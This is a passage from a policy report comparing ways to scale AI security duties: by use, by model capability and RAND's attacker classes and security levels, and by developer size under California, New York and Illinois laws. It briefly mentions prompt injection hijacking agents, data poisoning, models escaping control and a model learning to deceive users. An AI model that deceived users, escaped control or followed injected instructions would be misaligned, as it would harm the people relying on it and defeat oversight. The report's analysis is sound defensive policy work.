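The drawback is that taking the highest score across many dimensions places most agents near the top. If each dimension had an independent one-in-ten chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be in Tier 3. With only three dimensions, the figure would be 27%. Real scores tend to rise together, so the difference is probably smaller in practice, but none of the seven examples was placed in Tier 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may seem too restrictive. They mention that speech-recognition tools in the UK's National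 Health Service had high-risk features and went on to improve clinical efficiency. They reply that flagging a risk early lets developers add protections while the product is still changing. That is plausible, but their examples are hypothetical and can't show whether the extra controls would be worthwhile.

### Why use may be a better guide than size

An attacker who takes over an AI system can do what the system can do. If the system can change a vendor's code, so can the attacker, and customers who install that code are at risk whatever the vendor's size. Liu and colleagues cite the security researcher Ari Marzouk, who reported more than 30 vulnerabilities across more than ten AI coding tools in December 2025. Some let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer, and the severity depends on what that computer can access.

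Failures without an attacker follow the same pattern. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed move to the side of the road with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve and colleagues reconstruct the case in their work on auditing AI and find weaknesses in perception, control and remote assistance. They set a higher target for a safeguard when a failure would have a greater physical impact. Their method makes no allowance for smaller operators, and such an allowance would be hard to defend to the injured pedestrian.

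Scaling by use also lets an organisation match its security effort to each system. The retailer can protect its payment systems heavily and spend little on the leave chatbot. Owners can move a system to a lower tier by removing access that they can't afford to secure.

Scaling controls by use doesn't make them cheaper, and a twelve-person company may be unable to meet Level 3. This problem has no easy solution within such a framework. Defenders would reply that a company that can neither secure nor restrict a dangerous system shouldn't sell it. This seems right where the harm would fall on other people, who didn't agree to accept a higher risk because the vendor was small.

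### Who does the rating

In all of these schemes, the first rating comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. An agency that rates a system moderate instead of high starts with 83 fewer controls. Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides whether its system is on the list, and can also decide that a listed system is exempt, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

Even honest raters can score a system wrongly. Liu and colleagues describe payment agents as making purchases and payments, but they give their typical payment agent a 1 for what it may do, which is the score for read-only or advisory systems. If the agent could complete a payment by itself, it would have full authority to carry out transactions, which scores 3 and would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues call subjective scoring a main limitation of ARC and hope that detailed rubrics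 and feedback will reduce it.

Defenders of self-rating answer that the owner knows the system best and that other people can check the result. In the federal method, a senior official must accept the risk before the system goes into use. A provider that claims the EU exemption must document its reasons, and authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. OWASP also suggests that buyers use its requirements to evaluate vendors. These checks should discourage the most obvious underrating, but only if someone carries them out. The report later considers how often owners misclassify their systems, alongside the evidence on compute and capability tests.

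### Uses that change after the rating

A rating describes a system as it was when it was rated. Suppose the retailer's leave chatbot at first only answers questions. The retailer then lets it approve leave, and later connects it to payroll so that it can correct unpaid days. Each change is small and may take an engineer an afternoon. By the end, a chatbot rated Level 1 as an information tool can change people's pay, and perhaps nobody has reviewed its rating since the start.

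The usual reply is to rate the system again after a significant change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC assesses an agent at one point in time, and ask users to reassess it when its capabilities, tools, data access or setting change. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose will take on the duties of a provider. The original provider will have to tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and give access for testing.

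This works when people recognise that something has changed, but less well when an agent gets one more permission every few weeks or the maker of a connected tool adds a new function. A better safeguard would be to tie the rating to the agent's permissions, so that it can't get write access to payroll until someone approves a new rating. This would take some engineering, but it wouldn't depend on anyone remembering to reopen a risk assessment.

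### Agents with no fixed use

A general-purpose agent might summarise a report, book travel and edit a customer database in a single day. Its vendor can't list every use in advance, and the company that deploys it may not know them either. If the vendor rates the agent by its most common use, the rating will be too low for some of its work, but rating by the worst possible use would put almost every such agent in the top tier.

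The EU assigns responsibility when a system is put to a particular use. A company that sets up a general-purpose assistant to sort job applications can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. This approach catches a company's deliberate decision, but it is less likely to catch a single manager who pastes fifty CVs into an assistant the company bought for writing emails.

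ARC's answer is to rate what an agent can access instead of what it is for. Nobody can predict every task, but a company can list the accounts, tools and data an agent can use, and can give the same agent narrower access in one department than in another. This is the stronger answer, and it fits the argument that harm comes from what a system can access. The drawback is that any agent that connects to third-party systems scores 3 and goes straight to the top tier. An agent that checks a public weather service would get the same tier as one that can delete a customer's files, unless the company makes finer distinctions of its own.

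Permissions are also an incomplete measure of risk. Two agents with the same access can do very different amounts of damage if one uses a much more capable model. A newly trained model may have no users, tools or assigned purpose, but its weights could already be worth stealing.

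## The case for scaling by model capability and likely attacker

If an unreleased model can help people build biological weapons, a thief who copies its weights can immediately use it to do so. Some frameworks therefore base the security tier on what a model can do and who would try to steal it.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

This approach comes largely from RAND (2024), a report on model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. They focused on weights partly because stealing them spares a thief the cost of training. They cite estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

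RAND sorts attacks into five classes by their operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and access behind them.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
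| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

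The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold at the other two steps. Insiders are in OC3 with criminal groups, despite having far less money and expertise, because they already have access. RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, though only some of the measures are the same.

Each security level should stop the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3. To decide which measures belong in each level, the researchers asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each of the 38 attack routes. The routes range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. In general, a measure against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. Eight routes are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5, so the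 defences against them start at SL4 or SL5.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but they agreed much less about spying, physical break-ins and what states can do. The evidence for the higher levels is therefore weaker, partly because states keep their best methods secret.

### What changes from SL1 to SL5

The levels are cumulative. This table gives some of the main additions at each one.

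| Level | Storage and network | Access to weights | Hardware | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption where practical, standard network security | Access controls and logs | Modern devices with built-in protections | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | Hardware security keys, logs of all sensitive actions | A record of every device on the network | Regular training and drills |
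| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices | Software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people | Suppliers chosen for security | A programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Isolated storage with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Special hardware for every outside connection | Confidential computing, which protects weights while the model runs | Occasional integrity tests |
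| SL5 | A completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone with access | Formal verification of key components, very few trusted suppliers | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require good ordinary security. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, researchers lose direct access to the weights. They can still run and test the model, but only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight.

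The hardware limit at SL4 works because frontier models are large. The least time a thief needs to copy one over the network is:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 1 megabyte per second. Even an attacker who controlled every computer behind that limit would need two million seconds, or about 23 days, to copy them, which would give the developer time to notice. At about four bytes per token, the same connection could carry 250,000 tokens per second, enough for about 5,000 users at 50 tokens per second each. A service with millions of users would need a much higher limit or many more connections, and either would let an attacker copy the weights faster.

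This trade-off may explain why the experts disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They were also divided over the most capable attackers. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed proposals. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

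### A draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, published a first draft of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes RAND's OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

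Like NIST's planned guidance for AI, the draft is an overlay on the controls in NIST SP 800-53. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain actions, which each organisation chooses. The draft applies this control to operations on the protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearances.

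The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. It can span several sites, but each link between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. Inside the network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each within a single facility. These run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and a physical limit on outgoing data slows any theft. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments, so that research can move faster.

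The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have radio shielding, double-door entrances and almost no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

An air gap also prevents a company from selling access to the model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. To do both, the company would need a second copy outside the air gap, and thieves would target that copy. RAND also found that companies would need more research before they could serve customers from a model at SL5.

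Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough without government help?
- Can anyone reliably detect hidden attacks in the data that enters the network? Current methods fail against sophisticated attackers.
- Can long-distance links between sites withstand a state? If not, companies may be unable to train one model across several sites.

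They also ask whether certification of a company's buildings by its own security chief means much, and whether privacy laws in states such as California allow the staff monitoring they want. Chips are another difficulty, because memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depends on the host computer's processor, which an attacker may control, and the makers of commercial AI chips don't promise protection against physical attack. Designing such protections takes years, so the target of 2028 or 2029 looks ambitious. It also leaves little slack, since OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028.

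### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival who can't steal a model may still be able to steal the know-how to build one. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to cover this know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights. These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a model needs. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

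The new framework lists 44 attack routes and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Six of the routes are specific to insights, such as learning them from former staff or poisoning training data so that a model reveals them. The twenty experts who took part considered human spying the most serious threat.

Model weights are harder to steal than ideas partly because the files are so large. At a transfer limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take weeks, but sending a short description of a new training method would take a fraction of a second. An employee could also memorize the method. RAND gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. Ideas are also harder to confine, because people need to discuss them and write them into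 code to use them, while a developer can keep weights on a few servers.

RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, the company informally limits research to the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, labelled documents and monitoring of how information moves between groups. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts travel and remote work. At ISL5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site.

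These rules could slow research considerably, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly accepted that strong protection was necessary and that it had serious drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed them. RAND leaves that decision to each company, which could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas.

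It's hard to say whether stealing a model's weights or stealing the method used to build it would be worse. Stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen method is useful only to a thief with the computing power and engineers to apply it. But a thief with those resources can use the method in every later model. Weak protection for methods therefore matters most when the likely thief is a rival state or a large company.

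### How developers tie security to capability

RAND's levels describe how to stop an attacker, but not which models need each level. Developers decide this using capability thresholds, and they test their models to see whether they have reached them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

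Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest link to RAND. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels and recommends a security level for each.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
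| Help with cyberattacks enough to cause severe harm | 2+ | Defenders could adapt and automate their own work |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm as a result | 2+ | The harm would be slower, and society could defend itself |
| Has already made AI progress much faster than in the past | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models sooner |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities |

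Level 2+ starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It can include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and 24-hour incident response. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to RAND's lists of measures.

Google DeepMind's reason for choosing level 2+ for weapons seems weak, because the person who steals the weights may not be the one who uses them. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could leak them online. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, and by 2024 RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model. A better reason for not going higher is that stricter security could hinder research, which the company mentions for other thresholds.

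Google DeepMind (2025) first attached security levels to its thresholds in February 2025. In April 2026 it added level 2+ and "tracked" capability levels for less severe risks, which have no RAND level of their own. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers both changes improvements but criticises the thin governance section and the reliance on the company's own judgement.

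That judgement matters because Google DeepMind can accept less than the recommended level of security for a model if the model is at least as secure as others with similar capabilities, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The company argues that strong security has little social value unless the whole field adopts it. This is a fair point about a single developer, since a thief can go to a less careful rival. But if every developer had the same exception, each could cite the others' security and none would have to improve.

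Anthropic has loosened its policy more explicitly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was a set of if-then commitments under which a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, mainly because its models could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. For ASL-3 security, it planned to require several people to approve temporary access to weights and to use fake weights to lure intruders.

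In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. This was a substantial exception, because a senior engineer who knows the security system well could be the most dangerous thief a developer faces.

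Anthropic (2026) then rewrote the policy in February. It now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The link between capabilities and safeguards is in the industry recommendations. Anthropic publishes its own security goals and grades its progress on them, but they aren't binding. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

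Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. On the last point, it cited RAND's finding about SL5. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and keeps the division between industry recommendations and company goals. Revisions in the spring clarified that the AI research threshold refers to AI doubling the pace of overall AI progress, and changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

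*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right. A public report of a security gap is useful if customers, governments or staff press the company to close it, but the old policy was meant to make the company act without that pressure.

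The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, sets out security measures for models with "systemic risk", a category that depends partly on training compute. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each developer sets its own security goal instead of following numbered levels. The goal must name the attackers the developer intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. This minimum roughly matches RAND's OC3. The goal must also take into account the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

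The Code's measures are similar to RAND's middle levels. They include encryption, tightly controlled interfaces, background checks, independent security reviews and a register of every place where the weights are stored. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

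### Why the value of the target should decide

Suppose two developers, one with 60 employees and the other with 6,000, have equally capable models. A state that wants such a model gets the same thing from either, so it will probably choose the developer that is easier to steal from. Rules that allow the smaller developer weaker security because of its size would make it the easier target. The smaller developer faces the same attackers as the larger one, although it might need more help to reach SL4.

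The harm after a theft would also be the same, because neither developer could take the copy back. As with a dangerous application, much of that harm would fall on outsiders. RAND makes a related argument that flexible frameworks, in which each organisation sets its own requirements, work reasonably well when the organisation bears most of the losses itself, but less well when a breach could harm society.

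Planning for a particular attacker also helps a developer avoid wasting money. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A better firewall, for example, won't stop a bribed employee. A developer that knows it faces only OC2 attackers can skip the shielded rooms and concentrate on passwords, updates and email security, while one that faces a state also has to guard against physical attacks and attacks through its staff.

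The main objection is that capability is hard to measure and attackers' intentions are hard to know. A developer may learn only after months of testing that its model has crossed a threshold, and until then the weights will have had only the lower level of protection. Some SL5 measures take years to build, so developers have to prepare for models they haven't trained yet, and may spend heavily on protection they never need. These difficulties are a reason to start the slow work early, as the SL5 Task Force recommends, but they don't make a developer's size a better guide to who will attack it.

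### What the levels leave out

RAND's levels address only the secrecy of model weights, which is one part of AI security. The 2024 report excludes poisoned training data and covers prompt injection only where it lets an attacker run code. If the twelve-person company rents its model, a hidden instruction could hijack its coding agent while the weights remained safe in the provider's SL4 data centre. The company would still need controls like OWASP's limits on agents.

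The levels also don't fit models whose weights the developer has published, because guarding one copy of a model that anyone can download keeps nothing secret. A hospital that runs such a model on its own servers still needs to make sure that nobody has altered its copy, but this is a different task from preventing theft. For open models, the capability approach is useful mainly before release, when the developer can still decide whether the risks justify keeping the weights private.

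Developers may be unable to reach the top security levels alone. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that governments could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. RAND also expects SL5 to need help from the national security community, and says ISL4 and ISL5 may need it too.

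Government help would not solve every problem. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, but a developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own country's intelligence services if they were willing to use state power against it.

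## The case for placing the heaviest duties on large AI developers

Three US states and some legal scholars use size to decide which AI developers have the most duties, even though a model is worth the same to a thief whatever the size of its developer. They treat size as a sign of where the danger is, whereas CIS uses it to judge what an organisation can afford. Only a few companies can pay to build the most capable models, so rules for those companies cover most of the work that could cause a catastrophe.

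The two ideas can give opposite results for the same company. Scaling by resources would require the retailer with 30,000 staff to adopt a long list of safeguards, but a law for large AI developers wouldn't apply to it because it trains no advanced models.

### Why regulate the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) call this approach entity-based regulation. They propose that the features of a company should decide whether the rules apply, rather than the features or uses of its models. They limit the proposal to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, which they expect five to ten US firms to build.

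The argument for placing the heaviest duties on large developers starts from how quickly models change. A law that applies above a fixed amount of training compute can miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding other ways to improve them, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. It is also unclear what computation to count when a developer uses one model to write training data for another, or restarts a failed training run from an earlier point. Two states could count differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold. The list of companies that spend the most on AI changes more slowly, and a legislator without technical training can understand it.

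Some risks also come from the company as a whole. A developer may guard a new training method so badly that a foreign state copies it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may use a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the staff and other software involved. Two models can be riskier together than apart if one is a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that has it. Rules that apply to one model at a time would not cover most of these risks.

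Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug company can't usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so US regulators largely supervise the bank itself. An AI developer is more like the bank because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model after release, and the developer has to keep watching for them.

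Regulators could instead apply the rules to any model with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage developers from looking for such abilities, since finding one would bring new duties that they could avoid by not testing. That would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks.

This objection also applies to the capability thresholds described in the previous section, because a developer that doesn't test whether its model can help make weapons won't learn that the model needs better security. The objection is to using capability to decide who has to test. There is still a good case for using test results to decide how much security a model needs. A law could require every large developer to test its models, and then require stronger protection for any that turn out to be dangerous.

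### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft a rule that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development towards advanced general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with training compute.

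A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to avoid such a rule by dividing its research between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law already deals with this tactic in other areas. For example, courts can treat related companies as one in bankruptcy and labour cases, and bank regulators look at who controls a firm. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a large company that buys its models from an independent startup whose spending is below the threshold.

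Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to address dangerous systems behind the frontier. If many developers could build models that help people make biological weapons, rules for the top five to ten would leave most of the danger unaddressed. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. Governments could restrict who may possess or use such models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They most clearly support investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Even then, they consider rules for the largest developers necessary, because the newest risks would appear in those developers' systems first.

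### How three states combine compute and revenue

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that combine the size of the company with the size of its training runs. California came first with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The text of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online collection of AI policy documents, defines two classes of developer:

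- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
- A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

Compute used in later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the 10^26 threshold. Under the affiliates clause, a company can't get below the revenue threshold by moving its sales to a subsidiary. The clause works much like the control tests that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

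New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. The state originally defined large developers by compute, then amended the act to use California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, whose definitions and thresholds closely track those in the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

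All three laws address catastrophic risk. California and New York define this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

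| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Security content of a large developer's published framework | How it approaches protecting unreleased weights | In detail, how it handles protecting unreleased weights | Cybersecurity, among other topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
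| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Further duties for large developers | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | The same summaries, plus disclosure statements, fees and, from 2028, yearly independent audits |

The incident deadlines apply to frontier developers of any size. The audits are the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. California's legislature had considered outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but dropped them before passing its bill. Illinois lawmakers passed their bill 52 to 5 and 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

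### What the laws require on security

In California, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same clause.

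Neither state sets a minimum level of protection. A developer could aim for SL2, RAND's security level for defending against an ordinary professional hacker, describe this accurately, and comply with the clause even if its model would attract foreign intelligence services. It could also redact details that would help an attacker. So on security, even the heaviest duties in the two laws mostly require a developer to have a plan and explain it.

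The California and New York laws make a large developer's framework binding. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The California maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company right at the $500 million line, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. A developer that can't meet its security goal can also avoid a violation by lowering the goal first, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

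Under the incident rules in both states, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same wording. If a foreign state copied a model and kept quiet about it, the developer might have nothing to report under that clause, even though a regulator would want to know about the theft before anyone got hurt. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered any unauthorised access to weights. The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a trade association letter, objected that this would include an employee who briefly gained access through a clerical error and changed nothing. The objection was reasonable, but lawmakers could have met it by excluding harmless mistakes.

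The laws also leave out part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want from entity-based rules. They cover internal use and insider theft of weights, but the security clauses in California and New York don't mention the know-how behind a model. RAND's experts considered this know-how harder to guard than weights. A large developer could comply with the weights clause even if its staff freely discussed a secret training method with outsiders.

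### What smaller developers have to do

A developer that crosses the compute line but not the revenue line has lighter duties. In California and New York, it must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. California also forbids it from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers. Illinois has a similar two-part reporting duty, in which only large developers must include summaries of risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

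A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to publish a framework, so it doesn't have to explain how it protects its weights. The California and New York clauses on civil penalties for reporting failures also name only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that failed to report an incident.

These laws don't cover companies that only use other developers' models. Under the RAISE Act, a company isn't a frontier developer just because it builds an application on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The twelve-person company with the coding agent has no duties under the act, and neither does a hospital that buys a triage assistant.

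California's SB 53 originally had only a compute threshold. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". In September, lawmakers raised it to $500 million but gave every developer above the compute threshold some basic duties. Compared with the July proposal, this removed most of the bill's requirements for a developer with $300 million in revenue and added a few for one with $50 million.

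### Is a startup's model any safer?

In *More on SB 53*, the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson argues that SB 53's revenue threshold contradicts the law's purpose. If the danger comes from what a model can do, he writes, a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Chilson isn't asking for stricter rules on startups, since he doubts that SB 53 is worth its costs for companies of any size. But his point also holds for people who take the risks more seriously than he does.

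The case for measuring a developer's size by research spending rather than revenue is especially strong for security. Suppose a developer with 60 employees has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has almost no revenue. Its model may be as capable as any in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the company, but California would give it only the basic duties because its revenue is so low. Thieves would have good reason to target it first, since it could hold a leading model without having to meet the heaviest duties.

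This example separates two ideas that SB 53 combines. Research spending is a sign of how close a company is to the frontier, while revenue mostly indicates what it can afford. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the September version as placing stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. The revenue threshold therefore eases the burden on smaller firms, much like the EU's simpler forms for SMEs, but it seems poorly aimed. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably also pay someone to document how it protects the resulting model, at least until such runs become much cheaper.

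Chilson also objects that firms may stay small to avoid the threshold, which is why economists generally dislike sharp size limits. He adds that revenue includes sales that have nothing to do with AI, and about 9,100 US companies sold more than $500 million worth of goods and services in 2024. That figure overstates the problem, because a bank or supermarket would have to train its own frontier model to become a large frontier developer, and Chilson himself expects nearly all such companies to license one instead.

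The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar criticism while the bill was before the legislature, arguing that it should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. They also cited the expert group that California's governor had appointed to study frontier AI, which cautioned that ordinary company-level thresholds can miss small but important developers and include large companies that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger can both miss important small developers. Including large companies that are only experimenting is rarely a problem for either, because SB 53 has a compute line and the trigger counts only spending on AI.

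California's legislature accepted part of this criticism in the law's findings. It describes its aim as tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. Chilson advises companies that rely on the exemption to plan for losing it. This seems sensible, but lawmakers may act only after a small developer has built something dangerous.

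### Would it be better to regulate uses?

Other critics think lawmakers should regulate high-risk uses of AI, roughly as the EU does, instead of regulating developers. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed an earlier version of SB 53 that contained the $100 million threshold. It pointed out that the same model can help run critical infrastructure or suggest a recipe, which need different safeguards. It also argued that a company with its own security experts can manage risks that a private individual can't.

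California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and warned that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and requires even less of small developers. It also requires much less of large ones, which probably made the narrow scope easier to accept.

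Ball and Ramakrishnan give two replies to the case for regulating uses of AI. The first is that some dangers arise during training and later users can't detect or fix them, so a customer can't be responsible for discovering, for example, that a model has learned to deceive its users. The second is that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. As they read it, a business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

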